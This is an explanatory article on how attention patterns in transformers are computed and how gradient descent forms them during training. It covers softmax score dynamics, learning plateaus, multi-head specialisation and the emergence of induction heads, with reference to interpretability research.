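# How attention patterns form in transformers, and how their formation is traced through training

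## What an attention pattern is and what its formation means

A transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much it takes from each position. Researchers can compute and plot these patterns for any text, but they have had much less success explaining why a head gives most of its weight to one word and little to the word beside it, or how training produced such a head.

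*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the components of this decoder-only version.

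The word "weights" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards. Attention weights are numbers that a head computes separately for every text.

### One head, step by step

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer, tens of thousands in some large models). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer is either a feedforward layer, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately, or an attention layer, which moves information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities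 for the next token.

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, eight in the original model. Take one head and one reading position i. From the residual stream at i the head computes a query vector q_i. From the stream at each position j, up to and including i itself, it computes a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, scaled down:

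s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_head

Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so with 64 entries a typical unscaled score would be about 8 away from zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients are extremely small and learning stalls. They therefore divided the scores by the square root of d_head, which brings the variance back to 1.

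The softmax turns the scores for one reading position into positive weights that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The attention pattern is the set of these weights for all reading positions. Positions after i get a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of zero, which prevents the model from using the tokens it is supposed to predict. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, passes the sum through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

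Because of the softmax, each attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions a head can read from. Suppose there are three positions, with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the second score rises to 2, the first weight falls to about 0.47, although the first position's key and score have not changed. The weights also depend on the number of positions. A position with a score of 2 among a hundred others with a score of 0 receives only about 7 per cent of the attention. Adding the same amount to every score changes no weight, because only the differences between scores count.

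An attention weight therefore depends on the scores of all the positions a head can read from. To explain why a head attended to one word, we have to explain both that word's score and why the other words did not score higher. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give this as a limitation of their method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, since it explains the scores but leaves the competition between them to manual inspection.

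### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this computation in an equivalent form that most later work has adopted. The query and key matrices of a head only ever act together, so one can multiply them into a single matrix, W_QK. If x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, written as rows, the score becomes

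s_ij = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d_head

The value and output matrices likewise combine into W_OV, and the head copies x_j W_OV from position j, before weighting. The product of the query and key matrices is called the QK circuit and determines where the head attends, while W_OV is called the OV circuit and determines what the head copies from there.

Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity in the first run came from forming the patterns.

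Elhage and colleagues also frequently saw a kind of error that shows the division between the QK and OV circuits. In a model with a single attention layer, a head can learn that "mind" is likely when "keep" is followed later by "in", and that "bay" is likely when "keep" is followed later by "at". The QK circuit links "keep" to both "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". No part of the head handles all three words together, so a head that raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

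A head can give a token a large attention weight and still move little information from it. When no position matches, heads often put much of their weight on a certain token, such as the first, where the value vectors tend to be small. Researchers therefore sometimes plot value-weighted patterns, multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

The outputs of heads within a layer also add together. The original description concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results. This makes it natural to study heads one at a time, but it does not show that each head does one recognisable job. Several heads may jointly produce a single behaviour, which researchers call attention superposition.

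A plot of an attention pattern shows where a head attended on one text. It doesn't show which properties of the query and key positions produced the score, or where the head will attend on the next text. Some authors nevertheless regard the QK side as the easy half. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls it "already legible" because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, and concentrates on the OV circuit. "Already legible" is fair only as a description of the pattern.

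### How earlier heads shape later patterns

In the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the token itself and, in many models, its position. A first-layer attention score is therefore a function of two tokens and their positions, so one could in principle tabulate it. From the second layer on, the stream also holds what earlier layers have written, which changes what a head's queries and keys contain.

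Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier head can affect a later one. In Q-composition the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and in K-composition it enters the key; both change the later head's attention pattern. In V-composition it enters the value, which changes what the later head copies but not its attention pattern. In the two-layer model they analyzed, only K-composition was significant. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, called induction heads, used its output to find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that came next.

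Kamath and colleagues found a comparable arrangement in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Early heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" beside it, so the stream at "Sally" held something like "name of an aunt or uncle". Later heads reading from the second "Aunt" matched on that information. When the researchers removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This example is a single prompt, and the intervention covered between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads, but in this case the later heads attended to "Sally" because of what earlier heads had written there.

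A pattern in a deep layer depends on both the head's own QK matrix and the layers before it. The matrix determines which combinations of query and key score highly, while earlier attention and feedforward layers determine which combinations are present. Position also affects the pattern. The original transformer adds a code for each position to the token's vector, so the residual stream carries positional information. Rotary embeddings, now in common use, instead change the query and key transformations according to position, so a score can depend on the distance between two tokens even though neither token's residual stream vector contains it.

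### Two meanings of "formation"

The phrase "attention pattern formation" can refer to two processes. Formation on an input happens each time a trained model processes a text. The model's weights are fixed, and it computes the pattern from the residual stream and its weight matrices. Formation in training is the process by which gradient descent changes those matrices, over the whole of training, until the model can produce such a pattern.

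Anthropic's interpretability team used the phrase in the first sense in April 2025, when Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported on their attempts to understand attention in language models. They asked readers to treat the results as remarks at a lab meeting rather than as a mature paper. They had split the subject into six questions:

1. How far do the heads within a layer share features among themselves?
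2. Do the conditions for where information moves and for what moves belong together, so that a single unit could describe both?
3. How many dimensions does such a unit use in the OV circuit?
4. How many does it use in the QK circuit?
5. How far do these units spread across layers?
6. How do attention patterns form, and how can one best understand the nonlinear action of the QK circuit?

They had preliminary results on several of these, and called the last "the core remaining problem". Most of the methods they had tried could not address it even in principle, because some took the original heads' patterns as given and traced the information that moved along them, while others worked only on the heads' values or outputs. They had also tried to train a substitute attention layer with many simpler heads, which could in principle have addressed the problem, but had run into technical difficulties.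 To explain how patterns form, they had recently begun work on QK diagonalization, a method meant to rebuild a head's pattern from matched pairs of query and key features. It had produced some interpretable features, but they had not yet found a version that reproduced the patterns faithfully with only a few features active at once.

Often this gap does no harm, since a researcher can look at many examples of a pattern and see what it is for. Jermyn and colleagues give multiple-choice questions as a case where it does harm. To answer one, a model has to attend to one of the options, and the interesting logic is all in how it selects that option. Kamath and colleagues, on the same team, later worked through an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". An earlier analysis, which had held the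 attention patterns fixed, traced the output "B" back to the letter B in the question. That is correct but doesn't explain why the model chose B, because an analysis of a wrong answer would have had the same form. To learn why the model attended to B, Kamath and colleagues had to break the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

The question is still open, and researchers are building new tools to study it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the properties that queries and keys match on without training an auxiliary network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of components of the weights. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) is an interactive display for investigating heads.

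None of Anthropic's six questions is about training, but the two senses of formation are connected. To say when something formed, a researcher must first be able to recognise it, usually in the finished model. A head that attends to the previous token is easy to recognise by measuring how much of its attention goes there. The ability to attend to the correct answer is harder, because a researcher needs to know how the finished model does this before looking for when the ability began to form.

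A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that represents one recognisable property of the input, such as "this is a first name". Features rarely match single entries of a vector, so researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large set.

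A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can apply the same measurement to a series of checkpoints to see when the result changes. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a model, for instance by multiplying a head's output by zero, to see what depends on it. A drop in performance is good evidence that the part mattered. Kamath and colleagues note that a later head may begin to attend when an earlier one stops, so unchanged performance is weaker evidence that the part did not matter.

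Checkpoints can clearly show how an attention pattern forms during training. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) follows four first-layer heads in a model that has to recall a codeword from earlier in its text. At training step 400, the heads attend to one default position, probably the start of the text or the most recent token, whatever the text contains. Later, their QK circuits have come to depend on content, and the heads attend to the place where the codeword first appeared, between 42 and 95 times as selectively as evenly spread attention would. For the other heads in that layer, the figure is at most 18 times.

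The date of formation still depends on what one measures. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares two measurements on the same heads: how strongly they favour a given kind of position, and how much ablating them harms the model's performance. The two measurements disagreed in two language models of about a billion parameters each. In OLMo 1B, the heads that specialise in attending to the first token showed essentially no such preference at step 1,000, with a selectivity of 0.6 against a threshold of 30 for counting the pattern as present. Yet ablating them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched control heads. Pythia 1B gave the opposite result at step 512. Its previous-token heads had a selectivity of 74, but ablating them did not change accuracy and improved the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces.

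The paper concludes that the pattern and its function are distinct and can appear in either order. This seems right for the previous-token heads, since a head can attend in a regular way before later parts of the model make good use of what it copies. The OLMo result is harder to interpret. It shows that those heads mattered at step 1,000, but they may have had a different function then, unrelated to the first token, that they later lost.

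## How gradient descent builds an attention pattern

Training begins with random weights. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss doesn't refer to attention, so a pattern forms only because shifting attention towards certain positions would have improved the predictions over many training texts. For a single head, one can calculate that shift exactly.

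### The push on a score

Take one reading position and leave out its index. The head's output there is o = Σ_j a_j v_j, with the output matrix already applied to the value vectors v_j. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to o, which is the direction in which o would have to move to make the loss rise fastest. The usefulness of value j is then

u_j = − g · v_j

A positive u_j means that a little more of v_j in the output would lower the loss. Training doesn't change the weights a_j directly, though. It changes the scores, and the softmax passes the change on. Raising score k by a small amount raises a_k at the rate a_k(1 − a_k) and lowers every other a_j at the rate a_j a_k. The chain rule combines these into

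−∂L/∂s_k = a_k (u_k − ū), with ū = Σ_j a_j u_j

This is the push that gradient descent gives to score k. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same expression with the opposite sign convention. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the expression has the form of a policy gradient, the reinforcement learning update that makes an action more probable if its reward was above the current average.

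Because the push depends on the difference u_k − ū, a position with a helpful value still loses attention if the head's present mixture is more helpful, and one with a harmful value gains attention if the mixture is worse. The pushes on all the scores add up to zero, so some scores can rise only if others fall. The push is also proportional to a_k, the attention a position already has, so a position with almost no attention gets almost no push, however useful its value would be.

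Suppose a head reads from four positions and only the first has a useful value, so u = (1, 0, 0, 0). With uniform attention, every weight is 0.25, so the weighted average ū is also 0.25. The first score gets a push of 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875, and each of the others gets 0.25 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.0625. With a hundred positions and one useful value, the push on the first score falls to 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about a nineteenth as large. A longer context therefore slows the start of learning even when the useful token is just as useful.

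If all the u_j are equal, every push is zero, because each position would contribute equally to the prediction. In a newly initialised model the u_j differ only by chance, so the pushes largely cancel when added up over many texts. The OV circuit therefore has to become at least slightly informative before the QK circuit can learn anything systematic.

The weight updates depend on both the pushes on the scores and the vectors in the residual stream. If training adjusted the merged matrix W_QK directly, each pair of positions i and j would add to it the outer product of their stream vectors, multiplied by the push on their score. Each text adds its own terms to the same matrix, and only what many texts have in common accumulates, for instance that queries with one property benefit from attending to keys with another. Training therefore produces a rule for forming patterns rather than one particular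 pattern.

### Why a plateau comes before the rise

The same formula explains why a pattern can seem to appear suddenly. In the example with a hundred positions, suppose a is the weight on the useful one and training adjusts only the gap between its score and the common score of the other 99. The push on the gap is a(1 − a), which is 0.0099 when a is 0.01, 0.25 when a is 0.5, and 0.0099 again when a is 0.99. The softmax multiplies this by a(1 − a) again, so the weight changes at the rate a²(1 − a)², which is about 640 times as fast at the midpoint as at the start.

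Real heads train the gap only indirectly, because each score is the product of a query and a key. In Agarwal and colleagues' equations, the gradient on the query is proportional to the keys, and the gradient on the key is proportional to the queries. If both are small, each slows the other's growth. A simple model of this effect treats the gap as the product of two trained numbers that both start at 0.1, so the gap starts at 0.01. The table compares how long each stage takes when the gap is trained directly and when it is this product, with the learning rate set to 1 and the usefulness held at 1.

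| Attention on the useful position | Gap trained directly | Gap as a product of two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 94 | 204 |
| 10% to 90% | 27 | 3 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 6 |

The product makes the plateau more than twice as long and shortens the rise to about a ninth of its length. Starting the gap at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the plateau by another 232 units. If both numbers start at zero, neither ever changes.

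Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, prove that if a matrix's two factors start out balanced and the learning rate is very small, the factorised matrix follows the same gradient as a merged one, but with an effective learning rate that increases as the weights grow. They show this for the OV circuit and extend it to the QK circuit.

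Holding the usefulness fixed is unrealistic, because it increases while the OV circuit is learning, then shrinks once the model predicts well and the gradient g fades. The last stage is slow even when the loss can always be reduced further. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves, for a simplified loss and starting point, that attention converges to a single position, but that the quantity driving the separation grows only with the logarithm of training time.

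The times in the table are for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny gradient does not necessarily produce a tiny step. With Adam, the events should happen in the same order but take different amounts of time.

### Values before scores

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied the plateau in a task simple enough to solve on paper. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output is a fixed matrix times the last vector. A model has to learn that matrix, and also that only the last position counts. Their simplified attention layer has one trainable score for each position and one weight matrix. Its training reduces to two numbers: w, which measures how far the weight matrix has aligned with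 the correct one, and Δ, the gap between the last position's score and the others. Close to the start they obey

dw/dt = (1 + Δ) / (T√d)

dΔ/dt = w / (T√d)

Both w and Δ start at zero. At first w has a small positive rate of change and Δ has none, so the weights change first, and attention starts to shift once w is above zero. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply. The factor T√d determines how fast both change, so doubling the sequence length T or quadrupling the number of dimensions d roughly doubles the length of the plateau. In simulations, the fitted plateau length grew as T to the power 0.99 and d to the power 0.49.

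Zucchet and colleagues distinguish two forms of repetition in the data, both of which shorten the plateau. In the first, the relevant token occurs B times in each sequence, so uniform attention gives it B times the weight and the plateau is about B times shorter. In the second, one particular token appears at the relevant position with probability p, as when a training set contains many texts about the same person. The model first learns the part of the matrix that handles this token. Attention then moves to the right position, which lets the model learn the rest of the matrix faster. By their formula, with 64 dimensions and p = 1/2, the plateau is about a quarter as long, even when the loss is measured on data without the repetition.

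In the simplified model, this second form helps only temporarily and makes learning slower in the long run. In more realistic models, it can also cause overfitting. The team trained transformers to recall which token had been paired with a given one earlier in the sequence. Repetition within a sequence sped up learning by as much as a factor of 4, and repetition across sequences by a factor of 2. With too much repetition, however, the models learned strategies that fail on ordinary data, such as choosing the most frequent candidate.

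In the simplified layer, attention scores don't depend on content, the relevant token is always in the same place, and there is only one head. So Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, using Adam, on a version of the regression task in which the relevant positions vary and a marker identifies them. The sharp transition remained, and the plateau's duration still followed a power law when they varied sequence length, dimension and repetition within the sequence. The exponents changed, however, to 0.80 for length and 1.29 for dimension. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made the plateau substantially longer. The direction of these effects therefore seems fairly robust, but the formula can't predict when a pattern will appear in a language model.

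*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) tested the learning order in an earlier experiment by freezing some of the matrices for the first 300 training steps. The experiment used text generated one character at a time from the character-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by a character chosen afresh for that sequence. Predicting that character takes an induction head, which relies on a previous-token head in the first layer. The second layer's output matrix could learn the correct associations on its own while attention was still close to uniform, but training the query-key matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned.

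Uniform attention mixes all the tokens in the context together, so the character to be predicted is certain to be in the mixture, while any other character is there no more often than usual. Over many sequences, this small excess is enough to train the output matrix to match value vectors to predictions. The predictions are still poor, but the u_j now differ systematically from position to position. The second layer's query-key matrix was then easier to train before the first layer's than after it, so learning went from the output downwards. Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in that order, can be enough to build the mechanism in an idealised setting.

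Bietti and colleagues got this clear result by simplifying the model. They keep the token embeddings and value matrices at their random initial values, set the query matrix to the identity, and use one head per layer. A real language model trains the embeddings, value matrices and query matrix together. They report similar observations with more standard components, but a later paper, *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), notes that their theory does not characterise the whole course of training. The need for some difference between the u_j carries over to any softmax head, but how long a real model takes to develop one has to be measured.

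Values come first only at the beginning of learning. Agarwal and colleagues describe the reverse later in training, when attention has often settled but the values keep improving. The two accounts are compatible because the gradient on each value vector is proportional to the attention it receives. When a position gains attention, it also gains influence over how the value weights change. Its value then becomes more useful to the queries that read it, which pushes its attention score up more strongly.

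A sharp attention pattern can also fail to form because the OV circuit learns too well. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained one-layer models on sequences that mix tokens typical of one class with tokens common to all classes, until the loss was close to zero. With the usual factorised weights, the models often predicted correctly while giving little attention to the informative tokens. This happens because g is nearly zero once the OV circuit can extract the answer from a diffuse mixture. By the push formula, every u_j is then nearly zero too, so attention almost stops changing.

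To check this, they fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the OV circuit. With factorised OV weights, a share of 20 per cent was enough to bring the loss close to zero, and increases above 40 per cent soon brought almost no gain. With a single merged OV matrix, which learned more slowly, the incentive to sharpen attention lasted over a much wider range of shares. As expected, raising the QK circuit's learning rate made attention more concentrated at a similar loss. They found the same tendency on real data sets, including one for subject-verb agreement, with predictive performance largely unchanged.

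The theory assumes one layer, merged matrices and orthogonal token vectors, none of which holds in a language model. But the experiments show that two models can learn the same task equally well yet differ in how sharply they attend, so a diffuse pattern doesn't prove that the relevant token was unimportant.

### What the push points towards

So far, the useful position has been given in advance. In text, it depends on how the tokens are related, and a model has to learn those relations from the training data. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) shows how the gradient can be used to find them.

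In their task, a hidden graph assigns each position at most one earlier position, its parent. Each token depends on its parent's token through transition probabilities that are drawn afresh for each sequence. The graph is the same for every sequence, so a model can learn it from the training data, but it has to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence. If every position's parent is the one just before it, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain, and an induction head solves the task.

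The gradient on the first layer's scores has the same form as the push above, apart from a small error term and a constant factor, but u_j now measures how strongly the tokens at positions i and j are related. For the parent of i, u_j is a form of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about another. Any other position is connected to i only through the parent, if at all, and information can't increase when it passes through an intermediate step. The parent therefore has the largest u_j, so its score grows fastest and almost all of the attention from i eventually goes to it. A position without a parent is statistically independent of all the tokens before it, so its u_j are all close to zero and its attention stays uniform.

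This proof is probably the clearest demonstration that gradient descent can find a dependency without anyone pointing it out, but it relies on several conditions that do not hold in language models. Nichani and colleagues fix the output matrix at its correct form and train the first attention layer before the second. Bietti and colleagues found that the second layer learns first, but the two results don't conflict. In the proof, the second layer starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, so it already makes the right comparison, though weakly. The first layer's gradient is proportional to that multiple, so the first layer would receive no gradient if the multiple were zero.

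The proof also assumes unlimited data and a graph tied to fixed positions. The same structure emerged in experiments where Nichani and colleagues trained all the matrices together, so training in stages seems to be a way to simplify the proof. The fixed graph is a more serious restriction. The word that a verb depends on may be two tokens back or twenty, so a head in a language model usually has to find the relevant token by its content.

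Nichani and colleagues also tried graphs in which each position has several parents. When a transformer had as many first-layer heads as each position had parents, each head learned to attend to a different parent. The researchers could not explain how this division arises, since the heads start out with only small random differences between them.

### Several heads learning at once

The heads in a layer add their outputs together, so they all receive the same gradient g at a given position. If they also start with similar weights, they have similar u_j and similar pushes, so one would expect them to learn the same pattern before they learn different ones. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) found this in experiments and analysed how the heads separate.

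Their data come from a high-order Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, here twelve. The twelve positions form three groups of four. The process averages the token vectors within each group, multiplies each average by a matrix belonging to that group, adds up the three results and applies a softmax to get the probabilities of the next token:

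x_t ~ softmax( Σ_k A_k · average of x_{t−i} over group k )

Each matrix A_k is 1.7 times as large as the next, so the most recent four tokens have the most influence and the most distant four have the least. A layer with three heads can solve the task by giving one group to each head. The head's attention averages the group, and its OV circuit applies that group's matrix.

Yüksel and colleagues trained a transformer with one block and three heads on 9,000 sequences over a vocabulary of 50 tokens. At the start, all the heads attended uniformly. By step 60, all three were attending mainly to the first group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group while the other two remained on the first, and by step 1,000 each head was attending to a different group. The researchers call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative.

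The model's predictions went through the same stages as its attention patterns. The researchers trained additional transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, and measured how far the full model's predicted probabilities were from those of each. The full model's predictions were closest first to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model. So at each stage, the full model had learned both where to attend and how to use the information it found there.

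Several variations help show what produces the stages. When all three matrices had the same size, the model learned one pattern first and the other two together. Making the most distant group the most important preserved the stages and made them easier to see, so the order follows statistical importance, not nearness. When the researchers started a simplified version with the attention matrices at exactly zero, the heads were identical, received identical gradients, and never learned more than the first pattern. The stages also appeared with a different optimizer, with a second block, and with unlimited fresh data.

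For the theory, Yüksel and colleagues replaced the prediction of tokens with a regression task and shrank each group to a single position. The correct solution is then a three-dimensional array of numbers, a tensor, which holds one matrix for each position and zeros at the positions that don't count. Each head contributes one matrix V_k, spread over the positions according to its attention weights s_k. Apart from a constant for noise, the loss is half the squared distance between the two:

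L = ½ ‖ Σ_k m_k V*_k ⊗ s*_k − Σ_k V_k ⊗ s_k ‖²

The starred terms are the correct matrices, scaled to unit size, and the correct positions, and m_k is the importance of each. The symbol ⊗ means spreading a matrix over positions. Training is therefore a tensor factorization problem, where the goal is to rebuild a given array as a sum of a few simple products. Mathematicians already know a good deal about how gradient descent behaves on such problems.

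In this version, heads that start out equal provably all converge on the most important position, provided that neither their values nor their attention favours another position at the start. Each of the h heads then contributes 1/h of the matrix for that position. Heads that start out nearly equal stay close to this course for a time that grows only logarithmically with their initial similarity. The values again change before the scores. When attention starts uniform and the values start at zero, the values grow in proportion to time, and the change in attention grows in proportion to the square of time.

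At the end of the competitive phase, the loss is nearly flat because the heads have saturated on the first position and the factor a_k makes the gradient towards any other position almost zero. If one head still has a small amount ε of attention on the second position, its value matrix begins to learn the second feature at a rate proportional to ε, while its attention changes at a rate of order ε³. The loss therefore goes through another long plateau, and the head's attention shifts away from the first position only after its value matrix has changed.

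During the transition, the departing head still reads mostly from the first position, so it applies part of its new matrix to the wrong token. The remaining heads cancel this error by learning a negative copy of the new matrix, which fades as the departing head's attention moves away. Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary negative component in a stripped-down transformer trained on the original task. This supports the theory better than the stages alone, since many models of learning produce stages. During the transition, the layer's function can't be inferred from the departing head's OV circuit, because the other heads remove part of what it writes.

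To prove that the departing head settles on the second position, the researchers also require the other heads' values to adjust immediately, and they assume without proof that the departing head does not return to the first position. The regression task also has uncorrelated inputs, matrices that are orthogonal to one another and clearly separated importances. Natural language has none of these properties. Its tokens are strongly correlated, and many dependencies matter about equally. In the experiments, stages overlapped when importances were similar, so a large model is likely to go through many overlapping transitions rather than a clean sequence.

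The amount of training data determined how many stages the model completed. With smaller training sets, the model version that did best on held-out data used only the most important groups. With 600 sequences, the model concentrated on the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. A pattern may therefore be missing because the data contained too little evidence for it, not because the architecture was unable to form it.

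## How induction heads form

Most of the results so far come from tasks designed to make a proof possible. Induction heads form both in such tasks and in ordinary language models, so researchers can compare the theory with real training runs. They understand how induction heads form better than how any other attention pattern forms.

An induction head helps a model continue something that the text has begun to repeat. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley", and some sentences later the model has just read a second "Mrs". If each word is one token, two heads in different layers produce the prediction in three steps:

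1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a mark to the residual stream that amounts to "the token before me was Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score to positions whose mark matches, so the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies "Dursley" to the position of the second "Mrs", which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

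The score depends on the mark and hardly at all on the word "Dursley", so the same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this two-head circuit as the standard account, but others are possible. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different circuit in the language model GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there.

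Neither head in the standard circuit is much use alone. The previous-token head's marks affect predictions only if a later head reads them, and without those marks the induction head's keys contain nothing to distinguish "Dursley" from the other words. Early in training, strengthening only one of the two heads barely lowers the loss, so we would expect the loss to plateau for a long time and then fall steeply, as with the product of two weights in the previous section.

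### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads at successive checkpoints of 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the large ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To count as an induction head, a head also had to raise the predicted probability of that token. Because the tokens were random, a head couldn't use grammar or meaning to find the right one.

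They compared these scores with in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The rise occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump there, the only stretch of training in which it became steeper instead of flatter.

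Individual predictions changed in the ways that induction would produce. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest one themselves: the window may be when a model learns to use the output of one layer in another, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

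k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The head learns the number α, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "Dursley" can contain "Mrs" without an earlier head, so a single layer can do the matching. Without mixed keys, one-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning. Mixing the keys made them go through the same abrupt change as deeper models, and made two-layer models go through it earlier. The one-layer result weakens the common-cause explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to read from.

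The most direct evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads from the trained network eliminated almost all in-context learning. Ablation gave less clear results in small models with MLPs, where in-context learning may also depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models.

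| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Changes in the large models were also harder to date, because these models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones. With so few checkpoints, two changes can occur between the same two checkpoints without being closely related.

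Later ablations provide some of the missing evidence for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while they predicted artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. This is causal evidence at a larger scale, but induction should matter most on artificial sequences like these, whose structure has to be learned from context, so the result doesn't show how much of the in-context learning on ordinary text depends on these heads.

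### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

To find out what delays the formation of induction heads, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training. They set chosen activations to ideal values from the first step and let gradient descent train everything else, a method they call clamping. Ablating a head in a finished model can show that the head matters, but not what delayed its formation.

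The researchers trained a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. The model had to predict that image's label. The researchers drew the labels afresh for each sequence, so the model couldn't memorise which label went with which image. At first it gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

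The circuit for this task has to attend from each label to the image before it, write that image at the label's position, match the final image to one of the written images, and copy the label at the matching position. Singh and colleagues ran the clamping experiments with a single second-layer head, holding different parts of the circuit at their ideal values.

| Held at its ideal value | Left to learn | Loss curve |
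|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | What that head writes, matching, copying | Much the same |
| Pattern and output of the first layer | Matching, copying | Much sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
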